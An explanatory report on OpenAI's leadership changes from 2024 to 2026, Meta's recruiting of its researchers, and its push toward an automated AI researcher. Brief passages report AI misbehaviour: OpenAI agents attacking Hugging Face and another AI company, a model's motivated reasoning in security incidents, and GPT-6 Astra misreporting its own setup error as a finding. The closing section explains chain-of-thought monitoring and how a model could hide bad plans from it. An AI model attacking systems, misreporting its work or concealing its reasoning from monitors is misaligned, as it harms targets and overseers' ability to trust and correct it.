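# OpenAI's leadership after 2024: research, products, safety and the competition for researchers

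## Who has run OpenAI's research and products since 2024?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a research lab. It is now a business controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Sam Altman, one of the founders, is chief executive. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public, probably in 2027 according to Fortune (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* that the sale could value the company at more than $1 trillion.

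OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. On its website, OpenAI describes it more loosely as "a system that can solve human-level problems". Neither definition includes a test, so people who agree on a definition can still disagree about how close AGI is. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released its first, o1-preview, in September 2024.

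Almost every senior job below Altman changed hands between May 2024 and August 2026. The research leadership changed first, within five months, and the two men who ended up in charge kept their jobs. The leadership of products and business changed later, and more than once.

### The handover in research

On 14 May 2024, OpenAI announced that its chief scientist, co-founder Ilya Sutskever, was leaving and that Jakub Pachocki would succeed him (OpenAI, 2024). Pachocki had led research projects at the company since 2017, and as director of research he ran the development of GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023. He also led OpenAI Five, a set of programs that learned to play the video game Dota 2 as a team through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for good results. He has a doctorate in theoretical computer science from Carnegie Mellon.

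The second change came on 25 September 2024, when Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, said she was leaving to make room for "my own exploration" (O'Brien, 2024, *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving*). She had run the company for a few days in November 2023, when the board removed Altman. Later the same day, Altman told staff that Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, were also leaving, according to Business Insider's *Read the note CEO Sam Altman sent to OpenAI staff*. Altman said the three had decided independently.

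McGrew wrote in his farewell note, which Neowin's *OpenAI leadership shakeup* reproduces, that Mark Chen would now lead the research team as senior vice president, "alongside Jakub as the Chief Scientist". McGrew would stay for two months to help. He called the release of o1 the best capstone his work could have.

OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025) announced Chen's promotion to chief research officer, McGrew's old title, on 24 March 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that his LinkedIn profile dated the job from January. In practice, he had been running the team since the previous autumn.

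Chen joined OpenAI in 2018 after some years as a trader building algorithms at Jane Street and other firms. According to MIT Technology Review's speaker biography, *Mark Chen*, he led the team that created the image generator DALL·E and the team that enabled GPT-4 to take in pictures. He also led the development of Codex, OpenAI's programming model.

McGrew's note put Chen in charge of the team and left Pachocki beside him as chief scientist, which suggests that Chen runs the research organisation and Pachocki sets its scientific direction. Pachocki's record fits that role. When OpenAI appointed him, it credited him with refocusing the company on scaling up deep learning systems, the large neural networks behind its models. But the division can't be sharp, because Chen came to management from research on reasoning and on models that handle images as well as text, so he has his own technical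 views on the work Pachocki directs. Outsiders blur the roles too. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, uses "the man running research" to mean Pachocki, who was still chief scientist that September.

The pairing has been stable by OpenAI's standards. Both men stayed in their posts when Meta recruited a group of OpenAI researchers in 2025, and through the changes on the business side.

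### Simo and the Applications division

The March 2025 announcement that promoted Chen also gave Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, more of the day-to-day running of the company, including expansion abroad and partnerships with firms such as Microsoft and Apple. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that Altman planned to spend more of his own time on research and products, but about six weeks later he hired someone to run products.

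On 7 May OpenAI (2025) published Sam Altman's message naming Fidji Simo "CEO of Applications". He had wanted to announce it a few weeks later, but the news leaked. Simo was then chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart and had earlier run the Facebook app. She had also sat on OpenAI's board for the previous year.

Altman described OpenAI as having three pillars: Research, Compute (the data centres and chips) and Applications. Simo took charge of Applications. Fortune (2025) wrote that her division contained all of the company's products and business operations, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI appoints former Instacart, Meta executive Fidji Simo CEO of Applications* (2025) cited a Bloomberg report that it also included finance. Research, Compute and Safety Systems (the organisation responsible for making released models safe) continued to report directly to Altman, who remained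 chief executive of OpenAI.

Simo's title therefore overstated her role in one respect, since Pachocki and Chen did not report to her and she had no formal authority over which models OpenAI trained. But in *The power shift inside OpenAI*, published in August 2025 as she finished her first week, The Verge expected her to oversee most of the company's roughly 3,000 employees. It described her task as turning "a chaotic, unprofitable startup" into a disciplined, publicly traded company.

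Her best-documented decision about priorities came in March 2026, when she told staff that OpenAI would concentrate on its core business and not be "distracted by side quests". Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* reported the message and also said she had just announced the purchase of a talk show, TBPN, which does not obviously fit that focus.

Some cuts accompanied or followed the message. OpenAI closed Sora, its video app, and Sora's head, Bill Peebles, announced in April that he was leaving. So did Kevin Weil, who ran the OpenAI for Science group, and Srinivas Narayanan, the chief technology officer for business applications. The decision to end side quests would explain Peebles's exit, but it does not easily explain Narayanan's, since the company wanted to sell more to businesses.

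By then Simo's title had changed to "CEO of AGI Deployment". The new title linked her job to the company's mission, but she still oversaw the teams that build and sell products.

On 3 April 2026 she told staff that she was taking several weeks of medical leave because of a relapse of a chronic condition, which she had discussed publicly before she joined. On 9 July, still on leave, she announced that she would give up the job and become a part-time adviser. She had held the post for eleven months.

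### Brockman takes over

In her April memo, Simo divided up her duties. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, took over the product organisation. Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, split the business side with Sarah Friar, the head of finance, and Jason Kwon, the head of strategy. Lightcap moved from chief operating officer to "special projects", mainly a possible joint venture with private equity firms to distribute OpenAI's technology. Dresser took over most of his old responsibilities. Kate Rouch, the chief marketing officer, stepped down at the same time, also for medical reasons.

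Brockman was meant to be a stand-in. In May he officially took charge of product strategy and began merging the product teams, according to The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"*, which drew on reporting by Wired. "Agentic" AI carries out tasks by itself over many steps, rather than only answering as a chatbot does. Brockman wanted a simpler line-up of consumer and business products before the share sale. He gave a central role in this work to Thibault Sottiaux, who ran Codex, by then the name of OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI said at the time that Simo had worked on the plan and that it expected her back.

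Her July announcement ended that expectation. PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo's Departure* (2026) reported that Brockman would oversee the ChatGPT business permanently. Parekh's *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* (2026), a newsletter summary of an article in The Verge, describes a summer reorganisation around revenue that also gave Brockman the company's "scaling" arm, meaning nearly all of its commercial operation. He reports only to Altman. According to the introduction to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he was also the public face of a model launch in September.

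Taking over a sales force in 2026 was a large change for Brockman, who had made his name as an engineer, first at the payments company Stripe and then at OpenAI. He told reporters in July that he had focused the year before on computing power and getting models built.

He soon changed its leadership. On 11 August Lightcap announced that he was leaving to "start something new". He had joined in 2018, served as chief financial officer until 2022 and built the first finance, legal and human resources teams, among others. Two days later Dresser's exit became public.

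Accounts of Dresser's departure differ. She wrote on LinkedIn that she had "made the difficult decision to leave OpenAI" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence*, 2026), and OpenAI (2026) thanked her and said she was leaving to pursue other opportunities. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* reported that Brockman called her in August and told her that her time at the company was coming to an end. She had been in the job for eight months. The Information's account is more believable, if only because OpenAI named her successor in the same announcement. Her successor is Dali Rajic, previously president and chief operating officer of the Google-owned security company Wiz. The announcement quoted Brockman but not Altman.

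### A plan or an exodus?

People close to OpenAI describe all this as intended. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* attributes the changes more to strategy than to the usual turnover in AI, and cites an unnamed source who calls them a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. On this account, Brockman is assembling a team to overtake Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, in sales to businesses. Parekh tends to agree. He sees OpenAI changing from a research lab with celebrity executives into an operating company with one operator. He considers some consolidation before a share sale normal, but finds so many exits in so short a time unusual.

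The Verge's *It's Greg Brockman's OpenAI now* covers the departures alongside a jury trial against Elon Musk, a trade-secrets suit from Apple and an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model hacked another AI company, and says Brockman "quietly amassed power" throughout. A companion piece is titled *OpenAI's executive exodus has one big winner*, and the number of departures supports the word "exodus". Besides the people already named, Zoph came back in early 2026 to lead enterprise sales and left again five months later, and several safety leaders left during the summer.

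The exits had different causes, so neither reading explains them all. Simo left because she was ill, and as late as May the company was planning for her return. Dresser's removal looks like a decision about strategy, but probably a recent one, since companies don't usually expand an executive's role when they already plan to replace her. In April OpenAI gave her most of Lightcap's work, and it later made her the main presenter at its event for business customers, where she interviewed Altman on stage.

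The claim that Dresser was "underperforming" is also hard to reconcile with the sales figures. Axios reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue from business customers rose 32% from June to July, and OpenAI said in its own statement that its products reached more than two million businesses, twice as many as a year earlier. Dresser can't take all the credit, since Parekh attributes much of the summer's growth to a cheaper model, GPT-5.6. Still, the claim of poor performance comes from an anonymous source, at a company that had good reason to present its departures as deliberate before a share sale.

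More likely, Brockman took over products by chance, when Simo fell ill, and then used the position to choose his own people. If so, the plan was real but began later than Axios's sources imply. The change also leaves OpenAI more dependent on two founders than it was in 2025, when it hired Simo to put an experienced manager between Altman and the business. Brockman has presented this as a strength. Parekh quotes him as telling CNBC, "I'm a constant, Sam is a constant."

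| Job | Holder | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Sam Altman | throughout |
| Chief scientist | Ilya Sutskever | until May 2024 |
| | Jakub Pachocki | from 14 May 2024 |
| Chief technology officer | Mira Murati | until September 2024 |
| Chief research officer | Bob McGrew | until September 2024 |
| | Mark Chen | led research from September 2024; title from January 2025, announced in March |
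| CEO of Applications, later of AGI Deployment | Fidji Simo | August 2025 to July 2026; on leave from 3 April 2026 |
| President, with charge of products | Greg Brockman | products from April 2026, officially from May |
| Chief operating officer | Brad Lightcap | 2022 to April 2026; announced his exit in August 2026 |
| Chief revenue officer | Denise Dresser | about December 2025 to August 2026 |
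| | Dali Rajic | appointed 13 August 2026 |

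## What did Meta's 2025 recruiting cost OpenAI, and how did OpenAI respond?

Three months after OpenAI announced Chen's promotion, Meta began hiring his researchers. Meta had fallen behind in AI. In April 2025 it released its newest language model, Llama 4, to a lukewarm reception. Quartz reported that researchers largely thought Meta had designed the model to look more advanced than it was.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, started asking for advice that month. The people he phoned included Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) summarises a podcast on which the two men later described the exchange. Two days after the call, Wang sent a memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's place. His first principle was "talent density", meaning that a lab doesn't need many people, but they have to be exceptional.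 His second was to be willing to start from scratch.

In June Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, and Wang moved to Meta as chief AI officer. On 30 June Zuckerberg announced a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Wang and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. Its aim, according to Fortune (2025), was "personal superintelligence for everyone". Superintelligence is AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. Zuckerberg named 11 researchers he had hired. According to Jackson (2025), *Meta's New Superintelligence Division*, seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one each from Anthropic and the start-up Sesame.

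Zuckerberg did much of the recruiting himself. Quartz, drawing partly on The Wall Street Journal, reported that he contacted OpenAI employees directly, invited candidates to his homes and set up a group chat called "Recruiting Party" with other Meta executives. He also promised candidates unlimited computing power. That may have appealed to OpenAI's researchers, since Chen has described them trying to make backroom deals for chips.

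### The $100 million claim

The best-known figure for Meta's pay came from Altman, who said on his brother Jack's podcast in June 2025 that Meta was offering many OpenAI staff "$100 million signing bonuses, more than that comp per year". He said that so far none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Siegler, in *$100M AI Signing Bonuses*, was struck by how many publications then reported the bonuses as fact.

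Lucas Beyer, one of the first people to leave, called the figure "fake news" in his case and that of two colleagues, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water* (2025). Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told an internal meeting that Altman was being dishonest. He said a small group of senior hires were getting extremely high offers, but as "complex compensation deals" rather than cash bonuses, according to The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent*.

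These statements conflict less than their tone suggests. Altman described offers, while Beyer described what he had accepted. Bosworth disputed the form of the pay and how many people could get it, but he didn't deny that a few packages were enormous.

None of the companies has published a contract. Wired reported packages of up to $300 million over four years, with $100 million available in the first, according to 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026). Meta may also vary payouts with its share price, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, so the reported value of a package is not guaranteed. Palazzolo and Huang, in *What Zuckerberg's New AI Team is Good At*, estimated that 14 new researchers would together cost Meta hundreds of millions of dollars. Taken literally, that is an average of between $14 million and $64 million each, which suggests that probably only a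 few people commanded $100 million.

Both men also had reasons to distort the truth. The Decoder suggested that Altman might have been trying to disrupt Meta's recruiting by leading candidates to ask for more. Bosworth was talking to Meta employees who had received no such offers.

### The researchers who left

The first eight departures became public within a few days. Reports about Trapit Bansal and the three founders of OpenAI's Zurich office appeared on 25 and 26 June, and Meta signed four more people on 27 June, according to Axios. In late July, Zuckerberg named one of those four, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of the new division. By then, more than a dozen former OpenAI employees had joined Meta's AI unit in two months, Fortune (2025) reported.

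The eight had worked on reasoning models (o1, o3 and o4-mini), images and sound, synthetic data (training material that AI models generate), and post-training (the later part of training, which shapes how a model answers after it has learned from a large body of text). Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman scoffs at Mark Zuckerberg's AI recruitment drive*, gives most of their roles.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Source |
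|---|---|---|
| Trapit Bansal | Co-created the o-series of reasoning models | Nolan |
| Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov, Xiaohua Zhai | Set up the Zurich office; specialists in computer vision | The Decoder |
| Shengjia Zhao | Led synthetic data; a "foundational" researcher on o1 | Nolan; Fortune |
| Jiahui Yu | Led the perception team; a research lead on o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 | Nolan; 智东西 |
| Shuchao Bi | Co-created GPT-4o's voice mode and o4-mini | Nolan |
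| Hongyu Ren | Led a post-training group | Nolan |

In a December 2025 podcast interview, Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*, Chen discussed a research organisation of about 500 people. Eight people are 1.6% of that, and a dozen are 2.4%. But share of headcount is a good measure of the loss only if researchers are easily interchangeable. Zhao was one of just over 20 foundational researchers on o1, so he was 0.2% of the research staff but nearly 5% of that group. At least four of the eight (Bansal, Zhao, Yu and Bi) had worked on reasoning models, which Chen describes as an unpopular bet that OpenAI made early and won. Zhao, Yu and Ren had led teams or areas of work, and the Zurich office lost all three of its founders at once.

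Colleagues and management disagreed about how much the departures mattered. Cheng Lu, a developer at OpenAI, called the departure of four researchers on 27 June "a huge loss" and was disappointed that the leadership hadn't kept them. The Decoder (2025) quotes the post, which Lu later deleted. Altman told staff that Meta had recruited some "great people" but "had to go quite far down their list". Lu's view of the researchers' ability is more reliable, because Altman was trying to stop others from following them. But both could be right, since Meta may have missed its first choices and still hired people OpenAI needed.

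The effect on OpenAI's research is less clear. The company released GPT-5 less than six weeks after the June departures, but most of the work on it must have been done before then, so the launch is weak evidence that the departures did no harm.

### OpenAI's response

On Saturday 28 June, Chen told staff in a Slack message that Wired obtained that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". Ngo (2025), in *'I'll fight to keep every one of you'*, reports his two main promises, that OpenAI was "recalibrating comp" (pay) and that he would fight to keep people but not "at the price of fairness to others". Seven other research leaders added messages. One warned that Meta would exploit the coming week, when OpenAI was closing most operations so staff could rest, to pressure people into deciding quickly and alone.

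Chen also wrote in the same memo that OpenAI had become too absorbed in product releases and in keeping pace with rivals. He called AGI the "main quest" and skirmishes with Meta "the side quest". Nine months later, Simo also warned against side quests, but she meant distractions from the core business.

Altman then called Meta's behaviour "somewhat distasteful" in a message and predicted that it would cause Meta "very deep cultural problems". He hinted at higher pay for researchers generally, not only for those Meta had approached.

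In August, on the eve of the GPT-5 launch, Altman announced a "special one-time award" for about 1,000 people, a third of the workforce, and cited "movement in the market", Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI offers one-time payouts to retain key AI talent*. The award covered researchers and software engineers in applied engineering, scaling and safety. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Announces Quarterly Bonuses To 1,000 Employees Amid GPT-5 Rollout*, top researchers were to get several million dollars each and engineers hundreds of thousands, in quarterly instalments over two years. The award reached well beyond the people Meta had targeted, as Chen and Altman had promised, and the instalments gave recipients a reason to stay until 2027.

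OpenAI also changed its rules on vesting, the process by which employees come to own the shares their employer has promised them. At most technology companies, new hires receive no shares until they have worked for 12 months. OpenAI had cut that wait to six months in April 2025, before Meta's campaign, and dropped it altogether in December, according to Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025). Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reported that Simo told staff the change would encourage new employees to take risks without fear of losing their jobs before they received any shares. The change made OpenAI more attractive to join, but it also reduced what new hires would lose by leaving early.

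OpenAI's stock-based compensation averaged $1.5 million for each of about 4,000 employees in 2025, or roughly $6 billion in total and 46% of revenue (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). The total for 2024 was $4.4 billion, which was more than that year's revenue and over five times the 2023 total. Share-based pay was therefore rising much faster before Meta's campaign than after it. Meta's recruiting can explain at most part of the $1.6 billion increase in 2025, because OpenAI was also adding staff.

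By December Chen was describing OpenAI's response to Meta's recruiting as a successful defence. He said on the Core Memory podcast that Meta had approached half of his direct reports before it hired anyone from OpenAI, and that all of them declined. He guessed that Meta had about $10 billion a year to spend on recruiting and said that with that much money it was bound to hire someone. According to Chen, OpenAI did not match Meta's offers "dollar for dollar", and people stayed for a fraction of what Meta offered because they believed in the research. *Inside Silicon Valley's 'soup wars'* (Roytburg, 2025) repeated his story that Zuckerberg had hand-delivered home-made soup to people he wanted to recruit. Chen had since taken restaurant soup to Meta's researchers.

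Chen had an interest in this version, since he was responsible for keeping these people and was recruiting others. He didn't say how many direct reports he had, and his claim leaves out everyone Meta approached after its first hire. But Bosworth, who had the opposite interest, conceded in June that OpenAI staff were turning Meta down. He gave a different reason, that Altman was countering the offers, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta's Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is 'Being Dishonest'*. The two explanations can both be true if OpenAI raised people's pay without matching Meta's.

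### Traffic in both directions

Avi Verma and Ethan Knight returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta, and Chaya Nayak, a director of generative AI products at Meta, also joined OpenAI, according to Particle.news' *Meta's Superintelligence Labs Faces Early Churn as New Hires Return to OpenAI*. The Financial Times reported that Zhao had threatened to leave and signed papers to rejoin OpenAI before Meta gave him the chief scientist title. Meta's spokesman replied that Zhao had held a leading role from the start, according to The Decoder, but this doesn't contradict the report.

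OpenAI was gaining people in early 2026. Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz returned in January from Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines. Thinking Machines had already lost another co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, to Meta (Fortune, 2026). In February OpenAI hired Ruoming Pang, whom Meta had recruited from Apple, and Pengchuan Zhang, a Meta scientist, to work on robotics and world models, which are AI systems that simulate physical surroundings.

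OpenAI hired staff from Apple, which sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees on 10 July 2026 over the alleged theft of trade secrets for OpenAI's hardware business. OpenAI said it had "no interest in other companies' trade secrets", according to Information Age. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters (*Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft*, 2026) that hiring hundreds of Apple's staff is legal in California, but that using confidential documents they brought along would be a problem.

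Meta later recruited people who built OpenAI's data centres, as well as its researchers. In April 2026 it hired Peter Hoeschele, Shameez Hemani and Anuj Saharan, who had run OpenAI's Stargate computing project, as 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026) reported.

That same month Meta's new division released its first model, Muse Spark, a reasoning model that works with images as well as text. It scored 52 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, between two of Anthropic's models of the time. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18. The division released an image generator and a video generator in July. In September Meta released the Muse assistant, an app that carries out tasks for its user, and it passed 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks. Muse Wonder followed in October, the division's first model that Meta calls frontier-class, meaning level with the best.

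Training people who then helped a much richer competitor catch up may have hurt OpenAI more than losing their labour. Yu's multimodal team contributed directly to Muse Spark. The recruits aren't the only reason for Meta's progress, since the company expects to spend $130 billion to $145 billion on capital investment in 2026. Meta also isn't self-sufficient yet, as it still pays Microsoft hundreds of millions of dollars a year to use AI models, according to The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back*.

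Meta has also had trouble keeping its expensive recruits. Yu announced in August 2026 that he was leaving after 14 months to start a company. Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch, reputedly one of the industry's best-paid employees, stayed until the Muse launch and then left.

Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, reported in August that Metz had left OpenAI again, seven months after his return, to work for Wang. Under OpenAI's old 12-month rule, a new hire who left that soon would have forfeited every share. OpenAI had abolished that rule the month before Metz came back, but neither company has disclosed his terms.

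## Where have Pachocki and Chen taken OpenAI's research?

OpenAI's present research direction began with the reasoning models that several of Meta's recruits had worked on. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay on OpenAI's website, Pachocki (2026) recalls that a project called RLSlow produced its first convincing results in mid-2023. The results gave him confidence that models that had already learned from large amounts of text could be trained further to form their own chains of thought, the written intermediate steps that lead to an answer, and that OpenAI could scale this training up. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, trying to absorb the idea that they would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves".

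OpenAI had begun to concentrate its research well before that. According to Pachocki, the company accepted around 2017 that computing power drives progress in AI, after several projects, including ones on robotics and language, kept improving with scale. It then sought far more computing power than it had planned and organised its work around "a small number of very scalable directions". He sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way, since people with access to computing power tend to be the ones who find them.

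If that is right, deciding who gets the chips is a large part of a research leader's job. In the Core Memory interview of December 2025, Chen said that he and Pachocki choose among about 300 projects and divide the computing power among them. The organisation has about 500 people, fewer than two per project, so most projects must be small or share staff. A project's share of chips is therefore a better sign of its standing than its headcount, which helps explain the backroom deals Chen has described.

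### The automated AI researcher

In June 2025 Chen told staff that AGI was the "main quest". That autumn Pachocki said on a company livestream that OpenAI expected to have AI that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported.

OpenAI calls the 2028 system an automated AI researcher. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 6 September, describes a system that works under human supervision on deep learning and alignment, so that each generation of models helps to improve the next. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) adds that the system would set its own research questions and need less human input than an intern. A further possibility is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of building its successors.

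Pachocki and Altman have named two priorities besides the automated researcher: delivering the benefits of AI for science and the economy, and giving everyone a "personal AGI". Pachocki calls the automated researcher by far the most urgent of the three. He writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research with more focus, but that it doesn't prioritise this because recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research are more pressing.

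The mathematics went remarkably well anyway. On 6 October OpenAI released a large collection of results from an unreleased model, hundreds of papers according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article in The Verge. On 26 October it announced three more, which OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presents together:

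- The model proved the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs in order to point in every direction, in all dimensions. Hong Wang had won a Fields Medal earlier in the year partly for the three-dimensional case.
- It disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption in computer science that no method can solve certain problems much faster than trying every possibility.
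- It proved that quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. This left open the "mass gap", the unsolved part of a famous prize problem.

These results contradict Pachocki less than they seem to. He notes that current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others, and proofs are easy to assess because a computer can check them. Strong mathematical ability may therefore be a by-product of training for something else. The amount of computing used fits this reading. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result in the 6 October collection took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

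Benchmarks show a similar pattern. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, set a record of 170 on a mathematics index. It scored 164 on the matching index for software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. OpenAI had not prioritised mathematics, and software engineering is much closer to the work of building AI. Chen and Pachocki decide how to allocate computing power, but they have less control over which abilities the models develop.

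The October results also gave an early view of how an automated researcher might affect a field. OpenAI described the manuscripts as "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to try to understand them. Researchers who spoke to The Verge took the results seriously but were tired of the stream of announcements, and many questioned why OpenAI should pick the experts. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November the physicists OpenAI had picked affirmed the computer-checked version of the physics proof, while the 1,147-page written version remained unreleased.

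### Has the research intern arrived?

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki said the model was finally the research intern he had wanted, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Three days later, the company announced that it had met the September target by its own measurements.

The best-known of those measurements is that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August. Before June, its agents had run for fewer hours than its people worked. OpenAI adds up the time that all its coding agents run, including the subagents that other agents start, and converts the total into eight-hour days. The agents therefore ran for 24.8 hours for each eight-hour human day, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. The ratio doesn't measure output, although Kahn reported it as "more than three days of research output". An agent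 that works on a bug for six hours adds the same amount to the total whether or not it fixes the bug.

The spending figures have the same limitation. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including project managers, and values the computing at the prices outside customers pay. Willison (2026), a software blogger, noticed that the median had stayed around $150 into July and then roughly quadrupled. His best guess is that staff had gained access to Astra. If so, part of the jump may reflect a more expensive model.

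The steps that agents don't do limit how much faster research can go. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and agents reduce that to nothing, the research goes at most twice as fast, however many agents are running. OpenAI accepts this and expects the tasks that are hardest to automate, and perhaps computing power, to become the bottlenecks. It doubts that overall progress will keep up with its usage figures. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more computing power than in 2025, so the increase wasn't entirely due to agents.

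Some of the less prominent evidence is better. Researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and one team stopped holding troubleshooting office hours because so few people came. Agents also completed more of their tasks in July than in January, at several levels of difficulty. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

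OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This standard is modest because it doesn't require a success rate or limit how much direction people give.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, applied a stricter standard. It gave six models real tasks from its own work and graded them as it would grade its employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average, level with Claude Fable 5.1, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing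 too little text, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

Hong and colleagues found that the models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended tasks that required judgement. In November, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard either.

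This doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, because Epoch asked whether a model could replace an employee, which nobody expects of an intern, and some of its tasks have little to do with training models. OpenAI has probably built the intern by its own definition. But that definition says the intern works "under human direction", and the Epoch results show how much this condition matters. A model that mistakes a setup error for a discovery is useful only if someone checks its work, and when agents run three times as long as people work, people have less time to check each hour of what the agents do.

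The weaknesses Epoch found are also what separate an intern from a researcher. Pachocki makes a similar distinction in his own work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, he told MIT Technology Review that experiments that used to take him a week of coding now take AI a weekend, but that he wouldn't let it "take the reins and design the whole thing".

### Pachocki's "An Alien Mind"

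Pachocki published his essay on the same day as the measurements. He starts from the claim that AI is "grown more than designed". Training repeats a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, and the result is too complex for anyone to describe fully. He argues that nobody can assume an AI will hold human principles, or apply them as a person would, because human minds develop in a completely different way.

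He divides alignment into two parts. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to achieve the goal people set for it. Value alignment is whether it holds to high-level principles and acts reasonably when its instructions are unclear or conflicting, or when its environment is unfamiliar or hostile. The boundary is blurry, since pursuing someone's goal properly means working out what they intended. He thinks value alignment matters more in the long run. Generalisation is the hard part, because smarter models will meet situations less and less like their training and need to keep the same values whether or not they believe anyone is watching.

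Labs mainly use two methods to train for this, and Pachocki finds a weakness in both. One is to reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, usually by having another AI grade the model's actions against a written specification. This works well on average, but it depends on which situations the training covered. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they followed a rule against manipulating people but violated the spirit of their training in other ways.

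The other method uses the text a model first learns from. Developers add material that encourages good conduct, or steer the model towards well-behaved characters it has already learned from the text. Pachocki worries that if developers then train the model hard on very difficult goals, it can learn motivated reasoning, twisting good-sounding thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. He thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model.

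In *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads this as a criticism of Anthropic and disputes it. He thinks Anthropic is shaping a new character that would itself want to stay good, rather than selecting an existing one. He grants that Anthropic's Mythos model used motivated reasoning, but thinks an AI with a good character should resist it better than one that follows rules. Neither he nor Pachocki cites an experiment that tests both approaches under the same pressure.

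Pachocki considers the ability to test alignment arguably more important than the training methods, since no satisfactory theory predicts how a model will generalise. OpenAI's main approach has been chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's reasoning for signs of bad intentions. For this to work, OpenAI must not reward or punish the reasoning itself during training. A model rewarded only for outcomes has no direct incentive to keep a bad plan out of its reasoning, but one also punished for bad thoughts could learn to stop writing them down and act on them anyway.

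OpenAI hid o1-preview's chains of thought from users because showing them would have created pressure to make the reasoning look presentable. Pachocki says that a secondary reason was to stop competitors from training on them. Even at its best, monitoring chains of thought catches only the plans that a model needs to write down.

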